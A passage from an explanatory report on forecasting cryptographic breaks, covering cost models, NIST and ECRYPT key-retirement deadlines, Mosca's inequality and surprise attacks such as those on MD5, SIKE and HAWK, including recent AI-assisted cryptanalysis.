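which gives 80 bits for 2018 and a little over 85 for 2026. The 2001 settings give almost 90 for 2026, and the whole difference comes from the growing budget.

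Lenstra applied the same limit of 40 million dollardays to factoring, so RSA-260, an 862-bit number, provides a rough test. If each graphics card cost $30,000, the 4,900 GPU-days for RSA-260 come to about 150 million dollardays. An 862-bit key would therefore still pass the 2004 test against an attacker with graphics cards, and a 1,024-bit key, at about 11 billion dollardays, would pass easily.

The estimate could be far lower for specialised hardware. A 2003 design described a $10 million device that would finish the sieving for a 1,024-bit key in under a year, which is at most 3.65 billion dollardays. If that figure halved every 18 months, it would be under 100,000 dollardays by 2026. The two estimates for the same key in the same year differ by a factor of more than 100,000. Nobody is publicly known to have built the device, and chip costs may not have fallen that fast, so the lower figure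 could be badly wrong. But we can't rule out from the public record that a state has got much closer to it than Lu did.

### Estimates that time has settled

Some older cost estimates have had a clearer test. The most famous appeared in August 1977, in the *Scientific American* column where Martin Gardner introduced RSA. The column included a message encrypted with a 129-digit key, now called RSA-129, and Rivest's estimate that factoring a number of about that length would take 40 quadrillion years. Volunteers factored RSA-129 in 1994.

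Faster computers explain only a small part of this error. When Rivest, Shamir and Adleman published their formal paper in February 1978, they used Richard Schroeppel's much better factoring method. They estimated that a machine performing a million operations per second would take 74 years to factor a 100-digit number. Their formula gives about 23,000 years for 129 digits. The volunteers used about 5,000 MIPS-years, so the formula's figure was less than five times too high. The close match is partly luck, because one of the paper's operations does not equal one computer instruction. Still, changing the algorithm had removed an error of more than a trillionfold within months, 16 years before anyone could check the result.

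DES provides a long test of cost models because the method of attack, trying every key, stayed the same. In 1977, the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman argued that a purpose-built machine could do this at a price a government could afford. Michael Wiener published a detailed design for a cheaper machine in 1993, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, built a DES-cracking machine in 1998. The prices and search times below come from Lenstra and Verheul.

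| Year | Machine | Price | Average search | Dollardays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Diffie and Hellman's proposal | $20 million | 12 hours | 10 million |
| 1980 | Corrected version | $50 million | 2 days | 100 million |
| 1993 | Wiener's design | $1 million | 3.5 hours | about 150,000 |
| 1998 | EFF's machine | $130,000 | 112 hours | about 600,000 |

Halving the corrected figure every 18 months gives about 250,000 dollardays for 1993, close to Wiener's design. It gives about 24,000 for 1998, when the EFF's machine cost 25 times as much. Lenstra considered the match reasonable. The projected cost had already fallen to that of the EFF's machine by 1991, seven years before the machine existed.

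The projection may still have been right about when a well-funded attacker could afford to break DES, even if it was several years too early about when the public would see it happen. The EFF was a small charity building a single machine, and its price included the design work, which estimates in dollardays normally leave out. A government that had built Wiener's machine in 1993 would have had no reason to announce it.

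The attacks on DES also show how much an attack's cost depends on the choice of hardware. The 1997 search used ordinary computers connected over the internet and took about four months. By Lenstra and Verheul's figures, the EFF's machine searched as fast as about 88,000 of the personal computers common when they wrote. An estimate based on the price of personal computers would have been hundreds of times too high.

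A published forecast of the cost of attacking the SHA-1 hash function can be compared with several later figures. In October 2012 Schneier published calculations by Jesse Walker, a cryptographer at Intel, of what a collision would cost on rented servers. Walker assumed that the attack would take about 2^60 steps and that the price of computing would halve every 18 months. He estimated a cost of $2.77 million in 2012, $700,000 in 2015, $173,000 in 2018 and $43,000 in 2021. Schneier concluded that organised criminals could afford a collision by 2018 and that a university project could afford one by 2021.

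| Date | Price on the 2012 curve | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | about $700,000 | $75,000 to $120,000 (researchers' estimate) |
| February 2017 | about $280,000 | $110,000 (first collision) |
| January 2020 | about $69,000 | $11,000 (improved attack) |

The curve was too high each time, mainly because it was based on the price of ordinary processors, while the researchers used graphics cards. The curve also assumed too few steps, which partly offset this error. The first collision took about 2^63 steps, roughly eight times as many as assumed.

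The price of that collision also depended on how the attacker bought computing time. The $110,000 figure is for an attacker who waits for cheap spare capacity in a commercial cloud. At the normal hourly rate, the main stage would cost an estimated $560,000, twice what the curve predicted. The curve's date was therefore two years too late for an attacker who could wait for spare capacity, but too early for one who had to pay the normal rate.

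Rivest made another long-range estimate in 1999, and this time the number of steps was beyond dispute. For the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, he designed a puzzle, LCS35, to take 35 years to solve. The solver starts with 2, squares it, keeps the remainder after division by a 2,048-bit number, and repeats this about 80 trillion times. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help. The only known shortcut is to factor the 2,048-bit number.

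Rivest estimated that a 1999 computer could do about 3,000 squarings per second. Using an industry forecast for chip speeds, he expected this to rise 13-fold by 2012 and another fivefold by 2034, to about 200,000 squarings per second. Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved the puzzle in April 2019, 15 years ahead of schedule. He used one core of an ordinary desktop processor for about three and a half years, averaging more than 700,000 squarings per second. A team using programmable chips finished a few weeks later, after about two months of computing.

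Clock speeds had risen less than the industry had forecast. Rivest misjudged how much arithmetic a processor could do in each clock cycle, which depends on the chip's design and the quality of the software.

These cases only partly support the idea that cost models stay accurate until the algorithm changes or someone builds specialised hardware. RSA-129 fits, and so does SHA-1 if graphics cards count as specialised. LCS35 doesn't fit, because Fabrot ran the intended algorithm on an ordinary computer and the estimate was still 15 years too late. The DES projection was too early even though the EFF used specialised hardware, because the projection had assumed such hardware from the start.

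The size of the errors depended on whether the algorithm changed. When it stayed the same, the estimated price or speed was wrong by a factor of about 2 to 25, which moved the date by two to 15 years. When it changed, as with RSA-129, the estimate was too far off to be useful as a forecast. A safety margin of a decade or two can cover the first kind of error but not the second.

### RSA-1024 in 2026

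The $32 million price for a 1,024-bit key is for factoring it, which some attacks don't require. One such attack is the signature forgery that researchers at the University of California San Diego and Inria, a French research institute, publicly demonstrated in September 2026. It took 1,380 core-years, which would cost about $120,000 at an assumed price of one cent per core-hour. Factoring the same key on the same processors would take an estimated 500,000 to 1 million core-years and cost $44 million to $88 million.

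The forgery works because unformatted RSA signatures can be multiplied. If a device signs 2 and 3, anyone can multiply the two signatures to get a valid signature on 6. The attacker asks the device to sign a huge number of chosen values, then uses a sieve to find a combination that produces a signature on something the device never signed. Because the attacker chooses the values, they can use the special number field sieve, which is related to the method behind the factoring records but faster.

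Jacobs reports that the forgery took about 2^65 operations, while factoring would take about 2^80. The researchers estimate that forgery would take 2^90 operations for a 2,048-bit key and 2^119 for a 4,096-bit key. The 2,048-bit estimate is 22 bits below the 112-bit level in NIST's draft guidance, or about 4 million times less work. The attack works only against systems that will sign values the attacker chooses. Some blind-signature systems do this so that the signer can't see what it is signing.

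Lenstra and Verheul's model estimates the cost of recovering the private key, so it doesn't cover this attack. A revised model would need a separate count of the steps required for forgery and a limit on how many requests the victim's device will answer. Without enough responses from the device, even an attacker with unlimited money can't forge a signature.

The San Diego and Inria team wrote its code by hand and used no graphics cards or AI, but expected both to lower the cost. The first reduction came less than two months later, on 6 November, when Google DeepMind announced that AI agents working under human guidance had repeated the computation with 3.5 times less computing time. WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026) reports that Nadia Heninger, a co-author of the original attack, and Thomé worked on the project with DeepMind's researchers.

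The new total was 391 core-years, according to SecurityLab's *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (2026) ("Four billion requests for one forgery: AI tested the limits of RSA"). Two agents wrote about 33,500 lines of code, ran 336 distributed experiments and fixed the errors without anyone debugging by hand. The computation took 3.2 days on up to 300,000 processor cores and 16 graphics cards, compared with five months for the original. The test was easier in one respect, because the agents worked against a software simulation, while the original team had used a real hardware signing device.

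Most of the saving came from better code and organisation of the work, with the underlying attack unchanged. In older cost models, each step gets cheaper only as hardware improves. If that cost halved every 18 months, hardware would have taken almost three years to deliver the same 3.5-fold saving. LCS35 had already exposed this gap, but there the software improvements built up over two decades. If agents can quickly optimise any published attack, a forecaster should probably estimate the attack's cost as if expert programmers had written the code, even when the only existing code is slow.

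The agents also weakened an assumption about which systems are exposed. Most real systems add fixed data, called padding, to a message before signing it. Cryptographers knew that this made forgery harder, but not by how much. DeepMind found that padding stops helping once the attacker controls about half of the signed block, and for one common format the threshold is 65 of the 128 bytes. Forgery remains much harder when the attacker controls only a 32-byte fingerprint, although DeepMind estimates that a new method makes it about 1,600 times easier. That estimate comes from a cost model, because nobody has run the method at a realistic key size.

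DeepMind's other result is about breaking many keys at once. The older models estimate the work needed to break a single key, but an attacker who wants many keys of the same length can share much of the work between them. Bernstein and Lange found in 2014 that, for very large keys, the constant in the exponent falls from 1.976 for a single key to 1.704 per key in bulk. WATTBA reports that the agents' method reduces the work for each additional 1,024-bit key by a factor of about 30 compared with earlier bulk methods. The shared preparation takes about as much work as breaking one key.

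At the prices in the worked example, the preparation would cost about $32 million and each key after that about $1 million or less. Breaking a thousand keys would then cost around $1 billion, compared with $32 billion in a model that prices each key separately. Nobody has implemented the method, and memory or communication costs could reduce the gain. If it works as calculated, an attacker who is already breaking hundreds of keys could also break one that isn't important enough to justify a $32 million attack.

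## Official deadlines for retiring keys and algorithms

Lenstra and Verheul let readers change any assumption they disagreed with. A standards body has to choose one set of assumptions for everyone, because thousands of organisations need a single date to plan around. The best-documented dates come from NIST, whose guidance is mandatory for US federal agencies and voluntary for everyone else.

### From a forecast to a date

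NIST set its first general minimum for key strength in August 2005, in SP 800-57. Until then, agencies could only follow industry practice, according to NIST's transition plan of March 2006. SP 800-57 required at least 80 bits of security through 2010, 112 bits from 2011 to 2030, and 128 bits after that. For RSA, those levels correspond to keys of 1,024, 2,048 and 3,072 bits.

To set such a schedule, a standards body chooses a security level and works out which keys reach it. It then estimates when attackers will be able to defeat that level, and retires it some time before then. The gap must allow for an attack that arrives earlier than estimated and, for encryption, must also cover the years the data has to stay secret. The body must also announce the date early enough for manufacturers to build replacements and for users to install them. In 2005 NIST gave a little over five years' notice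 of the first change and 25 years' notice of the second.

Grouping algorithms by security level keeps the schedule simple, but it can put very different risks under one date. The 80-bit class included 1,024-bit RSA keys, which the RSA-768 team judged about a thousand times harder to factor than the number they had just factored. It also included 160-bit elliptic-curve keys. The largest broken elliptic-curve key mentioned in *History of Cryptographic Key Sizes* (Smart and Thomé, 2021) had 112 bits. The work doubles with every two bits added, so a 160-bit key is 2^24, or nearly 17 million, times harder to break. NIST still included SHA-1 in the class in 2011, counting it as 80 bits "for the purpose of discussion", although researchers had published a 2^69-step attack on it in 2005.

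### The extension to 2013

*Transitions* (Barker and Roginsky, 2011), which extended the 2010 deadline, explains that NIST had chosen that date because research available in 2005 indicated that attackers would have broken 1,024-bit signing keys, or be dangerously close, by the end of 2010. Factoring then advanced more slowly than NIST had expected. Barker and Roginsky now thought that nobody would realistically be able to factor a 1,024-bit number until probably 2017 or shortly after. NIST let agencies keep signing with 1,024-bit keys until the end of 2013, both because of this new estimate and because some widely used protocols still required them.

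During the extra three years, the keys were "deprecated", meaning an agency could use them if it accepted some risk. After 2013, they were "disallowed" for making new signatures, but agencies could still check old ones. SHA-1 signatures followed the same timetable.

In 2005 NIST planned to retire 1,024-bit keys at about the time it expected them to be in danger, which left almost no safety margin. The 2013 deadline came three or four years before the revised forecast date. An agency that used a 1,024-bit key in December 2010 to encrypt data that had to stay secret for ten years would have obeyed the original schedule, but its data would have stayed safe only because the original forecast was at least ten years too early.

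Even the revised forecast assumed very fast progress. Factoring teams would have had to double their effective computing power about every eight months to become a thousand times more capable in six or seven years. If their computing power doubled every 18 months, the same gain would take 15 years.

NIST also extended the life of two-key Triple DES, a cipher that applies DES three times with two different keys, by limiting how much data could be encrypted with the same key. In July 2009, NIST was still proposing to ban the cipher after 2010. But the best attack is weaker when the attacker has seen less data encrypted under one key. With 2^n known blocks, the cipher's security level is about 120 − n bits, which is 80 bits for 2^40 blocks and 100 bits for 2^20. In 2011, NIST allowed encryption with the cipher until the end of 2015, provided that nobody encrypted more than 2^20 blocks, or about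 8 megabytes, per key.

### How the 2030 deadline changed

NIST's original schedule would have banned 2,048-bit RSA from the start of 2031. In November 2024, the NIST draft *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (IR 8547, by Moody, Perlner and colleagues) proposed deprecating it instead. Agencies would already be moving to post-quantum cryptography in those years, and a strict ban could have forced them to install longer RSA keys first and replace those soon afterwards.

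Under the draft, NIST would disallow RSA signatures of every key length after 2035. It would deprecate 2,048-bit keys, but not longer ones, five years earlier. The 2035 target came from a 2022 presidential memorandum. In slides from March, Regenscheid (2026) still described NIST's dates as proposed.

Three months later the US government brought forward the most important part of the migration. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order of 22 June, requires agencies' high-value and high-impact systems to use post-quantum methods for establishing keys by the end of 2030 and for signatures by the end of 2031. The order's deadlines don't cover national security systems, but the Department of War adopted similar deadlines. The law firm Skadden (2026) reports that all the department's systems must support post-quantum cryptography by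 the end of 2030 or face retirement, and must use it by the end of 2031.

Two days after the order, Vought (2026), the director of the White House budget office, set out the phases in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Agencies have until 2028 for inventories, pilots and early migrations, then until the end of 2030 to finish migrating key establishment on priority systems. Other systems have until 2035.

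Key establishment comes first because of "harvest now, decrypt later", in which attackers record encrypted data now and decrypt it once they have a capable quantum computer. Logins don't face this threat because a login signature only has to resist forgery when the other side checks it, so an agency can keep using RSA for logins until shortly before such a computer arrives. But a device whose signature-checking code nobody can update needs post-quantum signatures from the start if it might still be in use when one exists.

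A 2005 schedule set 2030 as the end of 112-bit security, based on expected improvements in computers and factoring methods. By that standard the date now looks extremely cautious, since factoring RSA-2048 on ordinary computers would cost thousands of trillions of dollars at 2026 prices. The government kept the date for its most sensitive systems for a different reason, the threat from quantum computers.

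### The ECRYPT reports

In Europe, the most influential recommendations came from ECRYPT, a series of EU-funded research projects that published reports on algorithms and key sizes between 2004 and 2018. The 2012 report recommended 96-bit security for about ten years of protection, 112 bits for about 20 years and 128 bits for about 30. The equivalent RSA key lengths were 1,776, 2,432 and 3,248 bits.

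By 2018 ECRYPT had reduced this scale to three categories, which Smart and Thomé reproduce. Its "legacy" category, for systems that users should replace as soon as possible but not urgently, started at 80 bits and 1,024-bit RSA. New systems needed 128 bits and 3,072-bit RSA for about the next ten years, and 256 bits and 15,360-bit RSA for longer.

Between the two editions, ECRYPT's recommended RSA key for ten years of protection grew from 1,776 bits to 3,072, even though the key it matched to 128-bit security became slightly shorter. ECRYPT had increased its safety margin by aiming for a higher level of security. Progress in factoring can't explain the increase, because the public record stayed at 768 bits from December 2009 to December 2019.

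National agencies also draw different conclusions from the same public evidence. For 2026, Giry lists a minimum RSA key of 2,048 bits under the guidance of NIST and the French agency ANSSI, and 3,000 bits under that of the German agency BSI. An attacker would need about 65,000 times as much work to break BSI's 128-bit level as NIST's 112-bit level.

### How the deadlines scored

| Scheme | Official position | First public break | Outcome |
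|---|---|---|---|
| DES | Reaffirmed in 1993 for five years | 1997 | Break came first |
| SHA-1 signatures | Acceptable to 2010, disallowed after 2013 | February 2017 | Retired three years ahead |
| 1,024-bit RSA signatures | Acceptable to 2010, disallowed after 2013 | Not factored by December 2026 | Retired at least 13 years ahead |

The 1,024-bit deadline protected agencies well, even though the forecast behind it may have been far too early. If "realistically factored" means a public factorisation, Barker and Roginsky's estimate was at least about nine years too early. They may have been right about a well-funded state, since an intelligence agency could afford the estimated cost. Government agencies that met the 2013 deadline were safe in either case, unless a state had secretly factored a 1,024-bit key much earlier. Meeting the deadline also protected them from the signature forgery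 of September 2026, which doesn't require factoring and which NIST had not mentioned in its reasoning.

DES is the clearest case of official approval lasting too long. NIST reaffirmed the 56-bit cipher at the end of 1993, even though Wiener had already published a detailed design and cost estimate that year for a machine to crack it. The machine would cost $1 million, which a government or a large company could afford. Volunteers found a key in 1997 and the EFF built a cracking machine a year later, both without new mathematics.

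The delay in retiring DES probably had more to do with NIST's lack of a ready successor than with any forecast. NIST announced a competition to replace DES only in 1997 and chose the winner, now called AES, in 2000. A deadline is hard to enforce when users have nothing approved to move to. The delay continued long after DES was broken. Under the March 2006 plan, agencies could keep using keys weaker than 80 bits until 19 May 2007, although NIST strongly advised against it.

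Guidance can also fail by recommending a weak replacement. In 1996 Hans Dobbertin found a collision in a component of MD5, a widely used hash function, and cryptographers began telling people to stop using MD5. Many recommended SHA-1 instead. Xiaoyun Wang's team announced a collision for full MD5 in 2004 and a theoretical attack on SHA-1 a year later. People who had switched to SHA-1 soon had to plan a second migration, but the advice still helped them, because the first public SHA-1 collision came more than 12 years after the one for MD5.

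### Mosca's inequality

An organisation that knows when a cipher will fail still has to work out when to start replacing it. Michele Mosca, a Canadian mathematician, proposed a simple rule for quantum computers, which Moody and colleagues include in their draft. Let X be the number of years the data must stay secret, Y the number of years the migration will take and Z the number of years until a quantum computer can break the encryption. Some data will be exposed if

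X + Y > Z.

As with safety margins, what matters is the last data that users encrypt with the old method, here at the end of the migration.

Suppose a hospital agency starts its migration at the beginning of 2027 and must keep each record secret for seven years, and a quantum computer able to decrypt the records arrives at the beginning of 2039. Then X is 7 and Z is 12. If the agency finishes at the end of 2035, Y is 9 and X + Y is 16, four years more than Z. An attacker who had recorded its traffic from 2032 to 2035 could read records that should still be secret. If the agency finishes at the end of 2030, Y is 4 and the sum is 11, one year less than Z.

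For records that must stay secret for 25 years, X alone is larger than Z. Migration then can't protect data an attacker has already copied, but migrating faster reduces how much more is exposed.

The rule's weak point is Z, because any error in Z moves the latest safe starting date by the same amount. But an agency can use the rule without forecasting Z. If the hospital agency finishes at the end of 2030, only a quantum computer that arrives before the end of 2037 can expose its records. The agency can then decide whether to accept that risk, which is easier than predicting the year the machine will arrive.

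Y, the time needed to migrate, is less uncertain, and the record suggests that it is long. Moody and colleagues estimate that an algorithm usually takes 10 to 20 years to go from standardisation to full use. NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024, so past experience suggests that they will reach full use between 2034 and 2044. The 2030 deadline for priority systems allows a little over six years from publication.

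### How far use lagged behind guidance

Slow migration away from SHA-1 used up nearly all of the margin created by NIST's deadline. The CA/Browser Forum, the industry body that sets the rules for web certificates, let its members issue new SHA-1 certificates until the end of 2015, two years after that deadline. Google's Chrome browser stopped accepting public SHA-1 certificates in January 2017, and the first collision appeared the next month. Ordinary Chrome users therefore had a margin of a few weeks instead of three years.

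Uses of SHA-1 other than signatures have lasted much longer. In December 2022, NIST announced that it would finish phasing them all out by the end of 2030. That is 25 years after the first theoretical attack on the full function and almost 14 years after the first collision.

Like SHA-1, other keys and algorithms stayed in use after they were known to be weak. Smart and Thomé report that 512-bit RSA keys were still widespread in 2000, the year after a team factored one. MD5 remained in wide use for years after cryptographers warned about it in 1996, and in 2012 the Flame malware exploited its weaknesses to attack Microsoft's operating systems.

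Web browsing has moved to post-quantum cryptography much faster. Grover, Haile and colleagues (2026), in *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum*, cite Cloudflare figures showing that post-quantum encryption already protects more than half of the web traffic that people generate. They have ties to a company that sells post-quantum products, but they describe web browsing as a best case. Browsers and servers negotiate which algorithm to use and replace their session keys constantly, so a few large companies can switch much of the web with software updates. Software signing is harder to change because devices may rely on the same built-in key for more than a decade.

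A single notice period will be too long for web encryption and too short for equipment that nobody can update remotely. Vought's schedule partly allows for this by requiring agencies to identify systems that can't support the new methods and give priority to replacing or shutting them down.

### Are these dates forecasts at all?

A retirement date is a policy decision, so it may be unfair to score it as a prediction. NIST extended the 2010 deadline partly because protocols still needed the old keys, a reason unrelated to how hard those keys are to break. Barker and Roginsky (2024) later asked reviewers of their draft *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* whether retiring 224-bit hash functions at the end of 2030 would be an "unacceptable burden", which makes that date partly a negotiation with the people who have to meet it.

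Caution also costs money and can create new risks. The post-quantum signatures that Regenscheid lists are at least 2,420 bytes each, compared with 384 for 3,072-bit RSA, and the larger size can strain slow connections and small devices. An organisation that hurries may install a new algorithm badly, or choose one that cryptographers have studied for only a few years. As a precaution, an organisation can run an old and a new method together, so that an attacker has to break both. But Moody and colleagues warn that such combinations add complexity and usually lead to a second migration when users remove the old method.

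Extending a deadline gives every agency a reason to wait when the next one approaches. NIST published the three-year extension in January 2011, just after the original date had passed. Agencies that had replaced their 1,024-bit keys on time had spent money they could have spent later, and those that had delayed faced no penalty.

The objection is right that the 13 years by which NIST retired 1,024-bit RSA early are not a 13-year forecasting error. We can still score an official date, whatever mix of forecast and policy produced it, by checking whether it protected the people who followed it. Replacing a key too soon costs money, but replacing it too late may expose secrets, which no later upgrade can undo. This justifies a generous margin for encryption. The case for one is weaker for signatures that nobody needs to trust for long, and the later American deadline for signatures reflects that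 difference.

If officials publish their forecast, it can be scored separately from the deadline. In 2011, Barker and Roginsky gave both an expected date for the first realistic attack and an earlier date for retirement. For the 2026 deadlines, the White House order gives no expected date for a quantum computer, and Vought wrote only that one may arrive "in the coming decade". If no quantum computer exists in 2031, readers won't be able to tell from those two documents whether the government expected one by then or deliberately allowed several years to spare.

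## Attacks that no trend predicted

Cost models and official deadlines both allow for attacks that gradually get easier. They work badly when someone publishes an algorithmic surprise, a new attack that needs far less computation than the earlier trend implied. Such surprises ended the useful lives of several schemes that cryptographers had expected to last for decades. For each one, a forecaster would want to know what warning existed, how long before a practical break it came, and how much less computation the new attack needed.

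One way to judge the fall is to convert it into years of hardware progress. If computing power doubles every 18 months, an attacker who waits that long gains one bit. A paper that cuts the computation needed for an attack by 40 bits therefore helps the attacker as much as 60 years of hardware progress.

### MD5, SHA-1 and Flame

Rivest designed MD5 in 1991. It produces 128-bit fingerprints, so finding a collision should take about 2^64 steps. MD5 mixes the message into a running value, one block at a time. In 1996 Dobbertin found two blocks that the mixing function turned into the same output, but only from a starting value he had chosen. MD5 fixes the starting value, so he had not found a collision for the whole function.

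Wang's team found an MD5 collision in 2004, in about an hour on an IBM supercomputer. They worked out how a small difference between two messages spreads through MD5's 64 mixing steps, then chose the messages to control it. After the first pair of blocks, the two running values differ in only a few places, and a second pair of blocks cancels the difference. The attack took about 2^39 operations, 2^25 times fewer than the generic method, a saving equal to about 37 years of hardware progress. Nobody had publicly found an MD5 collision before, so there was no series of records from which to predict this one. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) credits the result with driving cryptographers to develop SHA-3, a hash function with a very different design.

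The 2005 attack on SHA-1 used similar methods and removed 11 bits of security, but cryptographers had more warning this time. SHA-1 is a slightly modified version of SHA-0, which the NSA had replaced in 1995 without publishing the reason. French researchers found a theoretical attack on SHA-0 in 1998, and a team published an actual collision in August 2004. Once the SHA-1 attack was public, forecasters had 12 years before the first collision to estimate what a collision would cost, based on the number of steps in the attack.

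Attackers used MD5 to do serious harm long after its weakness was public. The Flame malware, which researchers discovered in 2012 on computers in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East, spread by posing as a Windows update. Its makers had used a chosen-prefix collision to forge a certificate that appeared to come from Microsoft, because one of the company's licensing services still signed certificates with MD5. The cryptographer Marc Stevens reconstructed the attack from the certificate and concluded that Flame's makers had used an unpublished variant of the collision attack.

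Flame shows that somebody, probably a state, was doing original cryptanalysis in secret. It was not a failure of forecasting, though, because academic researchers had announced in December 2008 that they had forged a certificate with the same general kind of collision. Microsoft had years of public warning but missed one place where it still used MD5.

### Discrete logarithms in small-characteristic fields

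Much of the public-key cryptography outside RSA depends on the discrete logarithm problem. For example, when divided by 17, the powers of 3 leave remainders of 3, 9, 10, 13 and so on. It is easy to calculate the remainder from the exponent, but when the numbers are very large it is hard to work backwards from the remainder to the exponent. Some designers replaced the numbers with polynomials whose coefficients come from a tiny set, such as 0 and 1, because computers can multiply these quickly. Mathematicians call the resulting number systems fields of small characteristic.

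From 1984 until early 2013, the best attack on these fields had a running time of the same cube-root form as the number field sieve's. The attacker searched for polynomials that happened to split into small factors. The French mathematician Antoine Joux instead started from a polynomial that always splits completely and transformed it into many others that also split. This replaced the cube root with roughly a fourth root. In June 2013 Joux and three colleagues announced a quasi-polynomial algorithm, whose running time is the key's length raised to a power that grows only as fast as the logarithm of that length.

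The record for fields of this kind rose from 923 bits in mid-2012 to 9,234 bits in January 2014. The factoring record took 32 years to double in bit length, from RSA-129 to RSA-896.

Experts who knew about the new algorithms still underestimated them. In 2013 one team calculated the algorithms' effect on two elliptic-curve-based systems that designers had rated at 128 bits of security. The team concluded that the first would keep its full security and the second would fall to about 95 bits. Within months, Robert Granger, Thorsten Kleinjung and Jens Zumbrägel found a more efficient way to apply the algorithms. They estimated that the first system had about 59 bits of security, and they broke the second outright.

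At the Black Hat security conference in August 2013, Alex Stamos and colleagues warned of a small but real chance that the advance would spread and make RSA unusable within about five years. Thirteen years later, nobody has extended Joux's shortcut to factoring. Because the speakers gave the event a low probability, the fact that it didn't happen is weak evidence about whether they were right to warn of it.

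### Rainbow and SIKE

In 2022 researchers broke two candidates in NIST's post-quantum competition using ordinary computers. The first was Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005 that had reached the final round. Its public key is a large set of quadratic equations that only the signer, who knows how they were constructed, can easily solve. In October 2020 the cryptographer Ward Beullens published an attack that reduced the computation needed to break the smallest keys by a factor of about a million (20 bits). In February 2022 he published a much faster one, which recovered a secret key in an average of 53 hours on a laptop.

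SIKE fell more suddenly. In this scheme, two people each take a secret walk through a vast network of elliptic curves. To reach the same shared key, each must also publish where their walk sends certain points. In 2017 a researcher used these points to attack altered versions of the scheme, but his method did not work on SIKE itself. On 30 July 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used a theorem from 1997 to show how to recover the secret walk from the points.

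NIST advanced the post-quantum scheme SIKE to the fourth round of its competition only a few weeks before the attack. Quanta Magazine's *‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* (2022) reported that the attack took an hour and quoted the mathematician Steven Galbraith, who called it "quite a shock". Later improvements to the attack broke even SIKE's largest keys in seconds, so longer keys could not make the scheme secure.

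### How often new schemes fail

Nobody could have predicted the week in which SIKE would be broken, but the overall failure rate of new schemes is much easier to estimate. *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) tracks all 69 submissions to the first round of NIST's competition, which began in 2017.

| Group | Submissions | Broken by 1 November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
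| All first-round submissions | 69 | 33 (48%) |
| Unbroken at the end of round one | 48 | 12 (25%) |
| Selected by NIST for round two | 28 | 10 (36%) |

Bernstein counted a submission as broken if someone had publicly shown that its smallest proposed version was easier to break than AES-128, NIST's minimum requirement. This definition covers very different failures. Researchers had demonstrated attacks on 20 of the 33 broken submissions. For the other 13, they had only estimated how much computation an attack would take. One of these, EMBLEM, missed the requirement by 7 bits, which its designers could have fixed with longer keys.

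The count could also be too low. Bernstein treated a scheme as unbroken whenever published estimates left room for doubt. Under this rule he counted Kyber, which became the NIST encryption standard ML-KEM, as unbroken, although its designers estimated that breaking a revised version of its smallest key would take between 2^135 and 2^165 operations, a range that extends below the required 2^143. A later attack can also change the count. KINDI was unbroken in 2023, but Schneier (2026) reports in *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* that AI models have since found an error in its security proof.

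Breaks also come in clusters. The 12 failures after round one came from only seven attack papers, one of which broke four related schemes. This weakens Bernstein's finding that NIST's selections did worse than random choices. He calculated odds of less than one in a hundred by assuming that schemes fail independently, which he acknowledges they don't. He is also a long-standing critic of NIST's process and helped design several of the competing schemes.

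Still, the first-year failure rate in the post-quantum competition was close to that of an earlier competition. Bernstein cites an estimate that about a third of the 15 submissions to the AES competition in the late 1990s were broken within 12 months. In the post-quantum competition, 21 of 69 were broken in the first round, which lasted about 13 months. A forecaster who applied the AES rate in 2017 would have predicted 23.

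### HAWK and AES in 2026

A HAWK public key describes a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. It is a simple grid disguised by a secret transformation, and anyone who can undo the disguise can forge signatures. The usual attack is to search for the lattice's shortest nonzero vector, the step from one grid point to its nearest neighbour. The time this takes grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so halving the dimensions roughly halves the security level in bits.

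In July 2026 two Anthropic researchers published an attack that does this, which they developed with the AI model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 at the company's public prices. The researcher who guided the model was not an expert in lattices. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but was withdrawn from NIST's competition the day after the announcement.

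*Beyond LWE* (2026) estimated that recovering a HAWK-512 key would take about 2^108 operations, where the previous estimate was 2^150. For the larger HAWK-1024, the estimate fell to 2^182 operations, down from 2^288. The reduction for HAWK-512 is 42 bits, or 63 years of hardware progress. The attack remains impractical at both sizes. The researchers demonstrated it on HAWK-256, a weaker version that HAWK's designers had published as a challenge. The expected running time was three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server (The Hacker News, 2026).

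Unusually specific warnings preceded HAWK's failure. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), two mathematicians had proved in 2025 that an extra symmetry of the right kind would halve the problem, but nobody knew of one in HAWK's lattices. NIST had also asked researchers to look harder at the number systems HAWK used. Mythos found such a symmetry about two months after HAWK reached the third round. One of its agents had rejected the idea as infeasible before another made it work. In a preprint dated 17 July, another researcher had already used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to find a different, weaker attack on HAWK, so Mythos was not the only model that could help find weaknesses in the scheme.

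The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. It combined tools that specialists already knew. The attack that broke SIKE similarly relied on a theorem that had been in print for 25 years. Surprises can therefore come from published results that too few people have tried to combine, not only from ideas that nobody could have anticipated.

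Anthropic's other July result concerned AES, the cipher that replaced DES. AES-128 scrambles each block of data in ten rounds, and researchers often study weaker versions with fewer rounds. Mythos improved the best seven-round attack, which dated from 2013, by removing one of the guesses it required. This cut the running time from 2^99 steps to about 2^90, making the attack 200 to 800 times faster.

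But the attack does not affect the full cipher, and it still requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 chosen blocks, far more data than the world's computers could store. A version that balances data against computing time improves on the 2013 result by only 2.7 bits, or about four years of hardware progress.

### Lattice results and false alarms

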